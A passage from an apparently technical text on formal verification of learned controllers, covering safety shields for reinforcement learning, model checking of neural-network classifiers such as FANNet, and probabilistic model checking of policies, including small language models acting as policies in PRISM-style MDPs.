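Kamali and colleagues relied on an earlier proof in the theorem prover Isabelle to show that the vehicles' spaces never overlap. The proof assumes that all vehicles keep their distance and follow the same rule for changing lanes, but human drivers nearby may do neither.

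The division of labour between AJPF and UPPAAL has lasted better than the individual models. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) still cites it as an example of modular verification, and notes that systems which mix continuous motion with discrete decisions remain difficult to verify. In separate work on continuous motion, *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling* (2025) calculates bounds on the positions of all vehicles in a platoon under small disturbances, and uses them to prove that every vehicle avoids an obstacle. These bounds cover three seconds of motion, whereas a join takes about a minute.

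### Shields for learned controllers

A programmer wrote the platoon's decision rules. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its policy to reduce a numerical penalty. Engineers can check the policy after training or restrict its actions with a shield, which is a table of the safe actions in each state.

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) construct shields for systems with continuous motion. They train the controllers with UPPAAL Stratego, a branch of UPPAAL that computes and learns strategies. Their main example is a bouncing ball. Every 0.1 seconds the controller either hits the ball or does nothing, and a hit works only if the ball is at least four metres high. The ball must never come to rest, and each hit carries a one-point penalty.

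The ball's height and velocity are real numbers, so there are infinitely many states. The construction has five steps:

1. Divide the state space into a grid of equal cells.
2. For each cell C and action a, find every cell that the system can reach from some state in C after one period. Write C →ᵃ D if D is such a cell.
3. Start with the set of all cells that lie entirely within the safe states.
4. Remove every cell that has no safe action, meaning an action that leads only to cells still in the set. Repeat until nothing changes.
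5. In each remaining cell, allow exactly the safe actions.

Step 4 computes the largest set W with

W = Safe ∩ { C : for some action a, every D with C →ᵃ D is in W }.

Such a set is called a fixed point because another round leaves it unchanged. As with the marking of states for CTL formulas, the procedure always ends because the number of cells is finite.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall, with a gap of 1 to 4 and a speed of 0 to 3. In each step it brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates. This changes its speed by at most one, and the gap then shrinks by the new speed. The robot crashes if the gap reaches zero. The table shows the result:

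| Gap | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | any action | any action | brake or keep | brake |
| 3 | any action | brake or keep | brake | removed in round 2 |
| 2 | any action | brake or keep | brake | removed in round 1 |
| 1 | brake or keep | brake | removed in round 1 | removed in round 1 |

The first round removes the cell at gap 1 and speed 2 because the robot crashes there even if it brakes. The second round removes the cell at gap 3 and speed 3 because braking there, though it avoids an immediate crash, leads to gap 1 and speed 2. The third round changes nothing.

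In this example each action leads to a single cell. In a real grid it usually leads to several, because states that start in the same cell can diverge and outcomes are partly random. The construction treats the environment as an opponent that may choose any of these cells, however unlikely. This matters because a learner may accept a small risk if doing so improves average performance. In *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), a learner without a shield drove the vehicles of a platoon too close together, because the front car rarely braked from full speed to a standstill. There were no crashes when the learner had a shield.

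### Sampled transitions

Brorholt and colleagues prove that the shield is safe if step 2 finds every transition, because the grid is then an over-approximation of the system. But a cell contains infinitely many states, and for general continuous dynamics no algorithm can always decide which cells are reachable. So they simulate a few evenly spaced states from each cell, n per dimension, and record where each one ends up. For the ball, with 3.6 million cells, two actions and n = 4, this takes about 115 million short simulations.

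If the samples miss a transition that leads to an unsafe cell, the shield may allow an action that it should forbid. The guarantee then no longer holds, as happened with the file-deleting agent when the modeller forgot that a disk can be full.

To measure the risk, Brorholt and colleagues let an agent choose at random among the allowed actions for a million runs. They expected a random agent to challenge the shield more than a trained one, which may already have learned to act safely. On a grid with 900,000 cells, the ball's shield failed with n = 2, but they found no violation with n = 4 or more. The other systems included the following:

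| System | Task | Cells | Time to compute the shield, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | keep the ball moving | 3.6 million | 19 min |
| Cruise control | follow a car closely without crashing | 1.5 million | 36 min |
| Voltage converter | turn 10 volts into 15, within half a volt | 7.0 million | 1 h 19 min |
| Oil pump | keep the stored volume within limits | 1.1 million | 5 h 23 min |

None of these four shields allowed a violation. A million runs without a violation give a 99 per cent confidence interval of 99.9995 to 100 per cent for the probability that a run is safe. For the ball, where a run lasts 120 seconds, this excludes only failure rates above about one per 6,300 hours. The interval also applies only to the agent tested. A trained agent that follows the car ahead as closely as possible may spend much more time at the edge of what the shield allows.

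For the voltage converter, one shield passed all its test runs even though the safety proof did not apply to it. It was computed on a coarser grid with 310,000 cells, using two samples per dimension. With three or four samples, the same procedure found no safe strategy from the initial state. The first shield existed only because the simulations had missed transitions. It may still be safe, because a coarse grid also contains transitions that the converter never takes.

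A proof is possible for simple systems. Brorholt and colleagues used the tool JuliaReach, which over-approximates the reachable states, to obtain a ball shield that is safe by construction. This took 41 hours instead of 19 minutes, although the ball's motion is comparatively easy to analyse.

Finer grids also take more computation. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by four for the ball, which has two continuous variables, and by eight for cruise control, which has three. This is state explosion again, and it makes the method impractical for a controller with dozens of variables.

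### What a shield does to performance

A learner can train with the shield from the beginning (pre-shielding), or the shield can correct its actions only after training (post-shielding). *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) points out that both kinds of shield follow from the same most permissive strategy, but their effects on performance can differ greatly. In the cruise-control tests, the pre-shielded agent had an average cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for a post-shielded agent whose forbidden actions were replaced at random by allowed ones. Choosing the replacements to minimise cost reduced the post-shielded agent's average only to 10,768.

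The likely reason is that the post-shielded agent has learned a policy that relies on forbidden actions. The shield intervened 13.5 times per run on average, and each time the agent ended up in a state its policy did not account for. The pre-shielded agent learned the best policy it could find using only allowed actions.

Brorholt and colleagues also trained agents without a shield, penalising each violation by between 0 and 1,000 points. Agents with low penalties had the lowest costs of all but violated the safety property. Higher penalties made agents safer but did not guarantee safety.

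The method is now part of UPPAAL. In *Uppaal Coshy*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) report that all 10,000 test runs of the ball were unsafe without a shield and none were unsafe with one. The unshielded agent never hit the ball because its training penalized only hits, which makes the contrast less impressive. The shielded agent needed about 35 hits in 120 seconds.

Uppaal Coshy also merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions, which reduced the ball's shield from 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions. Replacing the ball's height with its energy made a grid of 1,300 cells sufficient and cut the computation time from 218 seconds to 5. Energy suits the problem because it stays constant while the ball is in the air, until the next hit.

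Uppaal Coshy can miss rare outcomes because it draws random effects at random, with the number of repetitions set by the user. The 2023 version sampled these effects systematically or used their worst case. The user may also leave variables out of the grid, in which case the new tool fixes them at their initial values. Leaving out the wrong variables can make the shield unsafe.

### Shields for a whole platoon

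A single shield for a platoon would need a grid over the speeds and distances of all its cars. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, tried this with three cars that had to stay between 0 and 200 metres apart. After 12 hours the computation was less than 3 per cent complete. When they reduced the maximum distance to 50 metres, it took 78 minutes, while separate shields for each car took 3 seconds.

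Separate shields do not work without further assumptions. A car can keep its distance from the car in front, but it cannot stop the car behind from hitting it. In the model, a collision stops both cars, and the car that was hit can no longer control its distance to the one ahead. A car that can be hit from behind therefore has no safe strategy. The solution is to let each car assume that the car behind keeps its distance, which that car's shield guarantees. The rearmost car needs no such assumption, so the argument is not circular.

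Computing the shield for one car took 6.5 seconds, and the same shield served all nine followers in a platoon of ten. The tests showed no violations. When the cars learned one after another under their shields, the total penalty, which measures the distances between them, was 26,435, compared with 71,871 for random allowed actions. The guarantee is exact for the model, in which speeds and distances take finitely many values. On a road, it would also require accurate measurements and a shield in every follower, since a human driver behind any of them would violate the guarantee's assumptions.

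Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for an order among the agents. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the outcome is unsafe only if both choose 1. Independent shields would have to forbid each agent from choosing 1. But if one agent commits to choosing 0, the other can safely choose 1. Their method checks all such commitments together, so agents can soundly rely on each other in a circle. The learner then selects the set of commitments that gives the best results.

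All these shields depend on a model of the environment. Brorholt and colleagues considered this realistic in 2023 because engineers can usually derive a model from physical laws. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, states that the necessary knowledge is seldom available in practice. The first view may be right for voltage converters and the second for traffic. *Robust Shielding* estimates the transition probabilities from samples and builds a shield that is safe for all values within the margin of error. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as new data arrive. This creates a conflict between safety and exploration because the learner has to try actions whose effects are still unknown.

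Such shields guarantee safety only with some probability, and the same probability is a much weaker guarantee if it covers a single step rather than a whole run. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), the basic guarantee is that the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.001, this guarantees only about a 37 per cent chance of remaining safe for 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds for a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds.

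## A trained neural network translated for nuXmv

A shield restricts a learned controller from outside, whatever its network computes. The alternative is to model the network itself and check that model. In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) did this for a small medical classifier, using the model checker nuXmv to study how much a patient's measurements can change before the network's diagnosis changes.

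A trained network's weights completely determine its calculation, so they also determine which transitions the nuXmv model needs. The difficulty is the number of possible inputs.

### Layers as assignments

A feed-forward network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, sums the results and adds a constant. Neurons in the hidden layers, between input and output, then replace a negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU. The predicted label is the one with the largest output.

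Take a toy classifier with two inputs, two hidden neurons and the labels A and B. For the inputs 50 and 40, the hidden neurons compute

max(0, 3·50 − 2·40) = 70 and max(0, 2·40 − 50) = 30.

Output A is the first of these values and output B is twice the second, so A wins by 70 to 60. The following model checks whether the label can change if each input is wrong by up to 3 per cent:

```
MODULE main
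FROZENVAR
  n1 : -3..3;
  n2 : -3..3;
DEFINE
  x1 := 50 * (100 + n1);
  x2 := 40 * (100 + n2);
  y1 := 3*x1 - 2*x2;
  y2 := 2*x2 - x1;
  h1 := case y1 > 0 : y1; TRUE : 0; esac;
  h2 := case y2 > 0 : y2; TRUE : 0; esac;
  outA := h1;
  outB := 2*h2;
LTLSPEC G (outA > outB)
```

The frozen variables n1 and n2 represent the noise. Each can start with any value in its range and then keeps it, so the noise is a nondeterministic input. Each definition abbreviates a formula, and all values are in hundredths to avoid fractions. Three of the 49 noise combinations violate the specification. One is n1 = −3 and n2 = 3, where A gets 63.1 and B gets 67.8. The specification holds for all 25 combinations when the range is ±2 per cent.

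This property is called local robustness, and it holds when the label stays the same for every input within a given distance of one particular input. The operator G adds little here because the network computes its answer once and nothing changes afterwards. A bounded check of a single state is therefore complete.

Trained weights are decimals such as 0.7312. nuXmv accepts real numbers, so FANNet can leave the weights unrounded and make only the noise discrete. A checker that works with a fixed number of bits needs rounded weights. With eight binary places, for example, 0.7312 becomes 187/256, or about 0.7305. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) checks fixed-precision networks as C code with the model checker ESBMC. The verdict then applies to the rounded network, which is an advantage if the device runs exactly that code. A model with exact arithmetic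 differs slightly from a program that rounds after every multiplication.

### A classifier for two kinds of leukaemia

The data came from patients with one of two kinds of acute leukaemia, ALL or AML. There were 38 training samples and 34 test samples, each with 7,129 genetic attributes. Naseer and colleagues selected the five most informative genes and trained a network with 20 hidden neurons and two outputs. (The paper gives it six input nodes, but the sixth is probably a constant.) The network correctly classified all the training samples and 32 of the 34 test samples (94 per cent).

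The analysis had three steps:

1. Translate the network into nuXmv's input language and compare its labels, without noise, with the true ones.
2. For each correctly classified test sample, let every gene's value change by any whole percentage within a wide range, and check whether the label can change.
3. If nuXmv returns a counterexample, narrow the range and check again, until the specification holds.

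At ±11 per cent, no combination of noise changed the label of any of the 32 samples. The most fragile sample determines this limit, and most of the others keep their labels under far more noise. *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) presents a successor called FANNet+ and reports results for wider ranges. Noise could change the label of three samples at ±20 per cent, five at ±30 and eight at ±40.

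The way the noise is defined matters too. It is relative, so a gene with a measured value near zero hardly changes at all, although a real instrument may be off by a fixed amount. It also takes only whole percentages, and a network can behave differently between them. Three ReLU neurons are enough to compute

max(0, n − 2) − 2·max(0, n − 2.5) + max(0, n − 3),

which is zero for every whole number n but 0.5 for n = 2.5. If this peak changed the label, a check of whole percentages would miss it. Naseer and colleagues state this assumption and call the tolerance an estimate.

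### Counterexamples as evidence of bias

To collect more counterexamples, FANNet adds each one it finds to the specification as an exception and runs the check again. Samples of AML were easier to misclassify than samples of ALL. About 70 per cent of the training samples were ALL, and Naseer and colleagues conclude that this imbalance had biased the network.

FANNet+ repeated the analysis with a second network, which predicts heart disease from 13 attributes, four of them subject to noise. Its training data had a 55 to 45 class split, and misclassifications occurred in both directions, though not equally often. This fits the explanation, but two networks are weak evidence. AML samples might instead lie closer to the boundary for biological reasons, and retraining the leukaemia network on balanced data would have tested this directly.

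The counts also need careful interpretation. A solver returns counterexamples in the order its search reaches them, so they are not a random sample of all the noise that changes the label. In 2019, no counterexample increased the value of the fifth gene, which suggested that only decreases could change the label. The much faster FANNet+ found far more counterexamples, and a few of them increased the gene's value. Checking the specification "the label is correct whenever the noise on gene five is positive" would have settled the question without counting.

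### The number of noisy inputs

With noise of up to ±10 per cent, each gene has 21 possible values, and five genes have

21^5 = 4,084,101

combinations. This is a small number for a computer. The network needs about 140 multiplications per evaluation, so trying every combination for one patient takes some 570 million multiplications, which is a matter of seconds. Such a test is exhaustive and gives the same guarantee as the model checker.

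Naseer and colleagues made this comparison with a test program in MATLAB. FANNet was considerably slower, but its running time and memory use grew more slowly as the noise range widened. The memory comparison is biased toward FANNet because the test program stored all combinations in a matrix before it started, which a simple loop would avoid.

Enumeration soon becomes impossible, with or without a model checker. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. If each pixel may only stay the same or become slightly lighter or darker, there are

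3^784 ≈ 10^374

variants of a single image. The size of the network matters much less. Ten times as many weights make each evaluation about ten times slower, while ten more inputs with 21 levels multiply the number of evaluations by 17 trillion. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) argues that the size of the input space is also the most important factor for its own method, which does not enumerate inputs.

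### From 388,963 states to three

FANNet's state graph has an initial state and one state for each pair of a noise combination and a label, so n combinations and C labels give 1 + nC states. For the heart-disease network at ±10 per cent, n is 21^4 = 194,481 and C is 2, which gives 388,963 states. Only about half of these are reachable, because the network assigns only one label to each combination. Since any noise combination can follow any other, the graph has about 1.5 × 10^11 transitions.

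FANNet+ leaves the noise as a symbol in the formulas instead of listing its values. All states with the same label then merge, and the graph has 1 + C states. The specification only distinguishes right from wrong, so even a network with a hundred labels needs just three: initial, correct and misclassified. The noise limit moves into the specification, which becomes

G correct ∨ F ¬within_bounds.

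The formula is true of a run if the label is always correct or the noise exceeds its limit at some point. A run therefore satisfies it even if the network misclassifies an input while the noise is within the limit, as long as the noise exceeds the limit later. But the noise can also stay where it was after the misclassification, and that run violates the formula, so the check still finds the fault.

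Naseer and colleagues only conjecture that the merger preserves the verdict, for two states with the same label and no transitions except to themselves. That case is easy to prove, because both states have the same future. Equal labels are not enough in general, because the merged states may lead to different states, as the file-deleting agent's two "ready" states did. This cannot happen in FANNet's graph. Every noise combination is reachable from the initial state in one step, so the merged graph reaches "misclassified" if and only if some combination changes the label.

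At the widest ranges compared, average checking time fell from more than 24 hours to 15 seconds for the heart-disease network, and from about 2.4 hours to less than a second for the leukaemia network. The paper reports an improvement by a factor of up to 8,000.

However, the problem is still hard with only three states. To decide whether the transition from "initial" to "misclassified" exists, the solver must determine whether any noise changes the label. This is the original question, and it is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so all known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. The speed-up comes from using a solver that works on whole formulas.

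### Random segments of the input space

FANNet+ was also applied to ACAS Xu, a standard set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds), 300 hidden neurons and about 13,300 parameters. The specifications cover large regions of the input space rather than the area around one input. One requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

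Leaving all five inputs symbolic over such regions was too much for nuXmv, so Naseer and colleagues split the problem. They first checked points on a regular grid, which took seconds and found no violation. Then they tried what they call random input segmentation:

1. Divide the range of each input into a few segments.
2. Choose one input to remain symbolic over its whole range.
3. For every combination of segments of the other four inputs, pick a random value from each segment and run the model checker.
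4. Repeat with a different symbolic input.

Every input checked in this way belongs to the original region, so any violation is real. A pass does not prove that the whole region is safe, so FANNet+ never reports that a network is safe. One specification used 3, 4, 4, 2 and 2 segments, which required 352 checks. Each check covers a single line through a five-dimensional box, so all 352 together cover none of the box's volume.

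The method was fairly good at finding faults. With a two-hour limit, FANNet+ found violations of that specification in 34 of the 45 networks. The dedicated verifiers Marabou and Reluplex found violations in 34 and 40 networks, respectively.

The paper also reports a violation of the fourth specification that both other tools had missed. The printed input is (1600, 3, 0, 1100, 720), but this specification applies only if the second value lies between −0.06 and 0.06. As printed, the input is not a counterexample and does not contradict the other tools' verdict.

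### Bounds for whole regions

Dedicated verifiers calculate limits on the outputs for all inputs in a region at once. For the toy classifier with noise of ±2 per cent, the first input lies between 49 and 51 and the second between 39.2 and 40.8. The first hidden neuron is at least 3·49 − 2·40.8 = 65.4, and the second is at most 2·40.8 − 49 = 32.6. Output A is at least 65.4 and output B is at most 65.2, so the label is A for every input in the region. This calculation takes one pass through the network and covers all real-valued noise in the range, including values between whole percentages.

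In larger networks such intervals become too wide, because they do not record that neurons depend on the same inputs. If two neurons both equal an input x between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the intervals allow anything from −1 to 1. Better tools bound each neuron by linear functions of the inputs, so the two x's cancel in the subtraction. If the bounds are still too wide, the tool splits the region, or treats a neuron's zero and positive cases separately, and bounds each part again. This adds detail only where a proof fails, as abstraction refinement does.

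Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools have converged on this approach, usually on graphics processors. The table shows some results of the winner, α,β-CROWN:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
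| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Malware classification | 0.1 to 1.5 million | 4,000 | 131 | 19 | 0 |
| Small images, fully connected networks | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |

Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, one of them without a graphics processor. The problems include the four specifications on which FANNet+ had spent up to two hours without proving any. Bounding regions is the better method for this task, since the difference in hardware is too small to explain the results.

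The CIFAR-100 result understates what α,β-CROWN can do, because the benchmark leaves out images that a basic version of the method could already verify. The competition's largest network had 138 million parameters, but some of its problems change only a single pixel, so its size is not evidence that a tool can verify it for large disturbances. One benchmark used two small vision transformers that classify small images. Their designers had reduced the number of layers because such networks are hard to verify, and each had fewer than 80,000 parameters, far fewer than a full-sized language model.

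The sentence benchmark comes closest to language models. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies them, for instance to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The verification covers only this small classifier. Each problem covers a box containing the numbers for several paraphrases of one sentence. Most points in the box probably do not correspond to any sentence, so a refuted specification does not mean that the classifier misclassifies a real paraphrase.

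The verdicts can also be wrong. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported proving 190 of 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two contradict each other on at least 19. The cause may be that one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that, because of rounding, violated a specification on one type of hardware but satisfied it on another. These results date from July 2025. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next round for July 2026.

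### Robust and wrong

A classification is locally robust if small amounts of noise do not change the label, even if the label is wrong. A network that answers "ALL" for every patient is robust to any amount of noise, and it would be right for about 70 per cent of the leukaemia training samples. FANNet avoided this problem by checking only samples with known labels that the network had classified correctly. In a clinic, a new patient's true label is unknown, and a misdiagnosis can be as robust as a correct diagnosis.

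The ±11 per cent also applies only around the 32 test samples, so it does not cover a new patient whose gene values lie outside all of these regions. FANNet+ is fast enough to repeat the check for each new patient, but this again only shows whether the answer is stable.

Specifications for a whole region of inputs, as in ACAS Xu, can rule out wrong answers, but someone must state which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Engineers can do this for an aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching. For leukaemia, they would need a rule that derives the diagnosis from five gene values, which would make the network largely unnecessary.

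## Learned policies and language models checked as probabilistic models

FANNet checked one output of a network at a time. A network used as a controller produces outputs repeatedly, and each action affects its next input. The result of an action can also depend on chance, such as whether a wheel slips. A vehicle fails the specification G ¬crash if it can skid off the road, however rarely. Engineers usually need to know how likely a crash is, and probabilistic model checking calculates this on a finite model.

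### Markov decision processes

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP). Like a Kripke structure, it has states, an initial state and labels. Each state has one or more actions, and each action has probabilities for the next state. Reinforcement learning adds a numerical reward for each action, which is not needed for verification.

All the tools in this section use the input language of PRISM, the probabilistic model checker to which AJPF exported its models. This MDP describes a delivery van in winter:

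```
mdp
module van
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 road, 1 ice, 2 home, 3 crash
  [drive] s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=2) + 0.2:(s'=1);
  [brake] s=1 -> 0.5:(s'=0) + 0.4:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=3);
  [creep] s=1 -> 0.6:(s'=0) + 0.38:(s'=1) + 0.02:(s'=3);
  [stop]  s>=2 -> (s'=s);
endmodule
```

On the road the van can only drive, which takes it home with probability 0.8 and onto ice with probability 0.2. On ice it can brake or creep, and braking is more likely to end in a crash.

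A policy is memoryless and deterministic if it always chooses the same action in the same state. Applying such a policy to an MDP leaves one action in each state. The result is a discrete-time Markov chain, in which each state has a single probability distribution over next states.

### PCTL and the probability of a crash

Specifications for these chains use probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). It replaces CTL's "on all paths" and "on some path" with a bound on a probability:

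- P≤0.01(F crash) is true in a state if the probability of ever reaching a crash from there is at most 0.01.
- P≥0.99(¬crash U home) is true if the van gets home without crashing on the way with probability at least 0.99.

Written without a bound, P(F crash) stands for the probability itself.

Suppose the van's policy is to brake on ice. Let r and i be the probabilities of ever crashing from the road and from the ice. Each is the average over the next states:

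r = 0.8·0 + 0.2·i
i = 0.5·r + 0.4·i + 0.1·1

Substituting 0.2·i for r in the second line gives i = 0.5·i + 0.1, so i = 0.2 and r = 0.04, and the policy violates P≤0.01(F crash). For a van that creeps, the second equation is i = 0.6·r + 0.38·i + 0.02. This gives i = 0.04 and r = 0.008, which satisfies the specification.

A model checker does the same for larger chains. It assigns 1 to the target states and 0 to the states that cannot reach a target, then solves one linear equation for each remaining state. It has to find the zeros first because the equation for "home" would otherwise be h = h, which any number satisfies.

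Counting visits to states confirms the result. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which applies Markov chains to the reliability of language-model agents, uses the classical formula N = (I − Q)⁻¹. Q contains the transition probabilities among the non-final states, and N contains the expected numbers of visits to them. A braking van that starts on the road spends an average of 0.4 steps on ice. Each of these steps ends in a crash with probability 0.1, so the crash probability is again 0.04.

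For very large chains, checkers usually start from zero and apply the equations repeatedly. For the braking van on ice, this gives 0.1, 0.14, 0.166, 0.1804, approaching 0.2. The value after k rounds is the probability of a crash within k steps. These results have a small numerical error, so "exact" in this literature means calculated rather than sampled.

PCTL also treats endless runs differently from CTL. The van could alternate between road and ice forever, so the CTL formula AF(home ∨ crash) is false. But such runs have probability zero, so the PCTL formula P≥1(F(home ∨ crash)) is true without the fairness assumption that CTL would need to exclude them.

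A checker can also leave the policy open and calculate the largest and smallest probabilities over all policies. For the van these are 0.04 and 0.008. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, notes that memoryless deterministic policies are enough to reach both extremes for properties like these. Any driver, including a language model with a long memory, would therefore meet a bound of 0.05. Only some drivers would meet a bound of 0.01, so verifying it requires checking the driver's policy too.

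### Building the chain from a policy

FANNet's solver had to handle a whole range of inputs at once, but in a finite MDP one can run the network on each state separately. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a reinforcement learning tool that works this way. The tool combines a simulator for training policies with Storm, another probabilistic model checker. Starting from the initial state, it queries the policy in every state it reaches and adds only the successors of the chosen action. Storm then checks the resulting Markov chain.

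This works for a network of any architecture, and the network's size affects only the time per query. The chain can also be far smaller than the MDP, because it leaves out everything the policy never reaches.

Several papers from 2026 apply COOL-MC to practical decisions. *COOL-MC* (2026) covers the maintenance of a network of bridges, and another *COOL-MC* paper (2026) covers the management of a stock of blood platelets. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) also checks the full MDP, with the choice of treatment left open. That MDP has only hundreds of states. In larger environments, a checker may only be able to handle the chain of a single policy.

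### A language model as the policy

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, put a language model in the network's place. Their policy has three parts,

π(s) = O(f(I(s))),

where I turns a state into a prompt, f is the language model and O extracts an action from its answer. The tool builds the chain as follows:

1. Take a state that it has reached but not yet processed, beginning with the initial state.
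2. Describe the state in text, together with the task and the permitted actions.
3. Send this prompt to the language model.
4. Parse the answer into an action. If it contains no valid action, use a default or report an error.
5. Look up the action's possible next states and their probabilities in the MDP, and add them to the chain.
6. Repeat until no unprocessed states remain, then pass the chain to Storm.

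The number of possible prompts is astronomical, but the tool needs only one prompt per reachable state.

Gross and colleagues tried five small open language models, which ran on their own machine through a program called Ollama. There were three tasks. In Taxi, a car must not run out of fuel. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid to a frisbee without falling through a hole. It moves in the intended direction with probability of only about a third and otherwise slips to one side. In Stock Market, a trader must not lose all money and shares. The table gives the probability of the bad outcome, with the number of states in the chain in brackets:

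| Policy | Taxi: empty tank | Frozen Lake: falls into water | Stock Market: bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

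On Frozen Lake, the reinforcement-learning policy is close to optimal. Gross gives 0.822 as the highest achievable probability of reaching the frisbee, which leaves a probability of about 0.18 of falling into the water. Four of the language models almost always fell in.

Mistral's perfect score is misleading. Its chain has four states and ten transitions, and on this grid the only policy that produces such a chain without reaching a hole is to answer "up" in every square. The agent then slides along the top edge forever and never reaches the frisbee, so P(¬water U frisbee) would have been zero. Like the e-mail program that stays idle, it satisfies a safety property without doing its task.

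The Taxi comparison is also uneven. The language model's prompt includes the gas station's location and an instruction to avoid running out of fuel, but it doesn't mention passengers or list an action for picking them up. The reinforcement-learning policy had learned to carry passengers, so its chain is much larger. DeepSeek-R1 gave two unusable answers in a chain of six states, so the default action probably contributed to its success. The verified policy is the combination of language model, prompt and parser, so changing any of them requires a new check.

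Language-model queries took most of the time. Llama took 678 seconds for 691 states, about a second each. At that rate, a million states would take more than eleven days. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took over four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake. The reinforcement-learning chains took at most five seconds.

Small language models with terse prompts performed poorly here, and stronger ones might do much better. Gross and colleagues set out to show that the check is feasible, and for such tasks it is, provided several conditions hold.

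### What a conversation history breaks

The tool requires one action per state, so the language model's choice must depend only on the current state and not on the steps that led to it. Most language-model agents don't meet this requirement, because each prompt contains the conversation so far.

Suppose a language model drives the van. It creeps the first time it is on ice, but once its history contains an icy stretch, it always brakes. The tool describes the state "ice" without a history, receives the answer "creep" and calculates a crash probability of 0.008. In operation, the first step on ice leads to the road with probability 0.6, to more ice with 0.38 and to a crash with 0.02. From then on the van brakes, with the crash probabilities calculated earlier. The true value for the first step on ice is therefore

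0.6·0.04 + 0.38·0.2 + 0.02 = 0.12,

and from the road it is 0.2·0.12 = 0.024. This is three times the calculated value and violates the bound of 0.01.

Adding a flag for whether the van has been on ice before can repair the model, but only because nothing else in the past affects the driver. If the driver's answer may depend on the whole conversation, two runs that reach the same square by different routes are in different states. With three possible outcomes per step, there can be 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, histories after 20 steps, and the number keeps growing as the agent runs.

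Limiting the prompt to the last few steps keeps the model finite. For Frozen Lake, the last four squares have at most 16^4 = 65,536 combinations. At one second per query, checking them all could take 18 hours. The agent would also have to run with the same limit in practice.

### Random answers

Language models normally draw each token at random. Gross and colleagues fix the random seed so that the same prompt always produces the same answer. Without a fixed seed, the answer the tool records would depend on chance.

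If a van's language model answers "creep" on ice 90 per cent of the time and "brake" 10 per cent, a single query probably returns "creep", and the check then passes with a crash probability of 0.008. The correct chain uses the weighted average of the two actions, so from ice the van returns to the road with probability 0.59, stays on ice with probability 0.382 and crashes with probability 0.028. Solving the equations gives a crash probability of 0.0112 from the road, which is above the bound.

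So the seed has to be the same in operation as in the check, because another seed may give a different policy, which the result does not cover. Identical answers cannot always be enforced, however. Gross used language models on a cloud service at temperature zero, which always selects the most likely token, and notes that even this does not guarantee the same output each time.

A better solution would be to put the actual answer probabilities into the chain, as *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) does for learned policies, but Ollama did not expose them at the time. For a language model that reasons at length before answering, even the token probabilities might not be enough, because the probability of an action is a sum over all the texts that could lead to it.

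### The environment model

The MDP must already exist in the PRISM language, with a manageable number of states and a probability for every outcome. This is easy for Frozen Lake because the game's rules define the probabilities. A coding agent acts on files, compilers and websites, for which nobody has such a model. The result is also only as accurate as the probabilities. If creeping on ice led to a crash with probability 0.03 instead of 0.02, and to more ice with probability 0.37, the van's result would rise from 0.008 to about 0.012.

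### A language model that writes the policy

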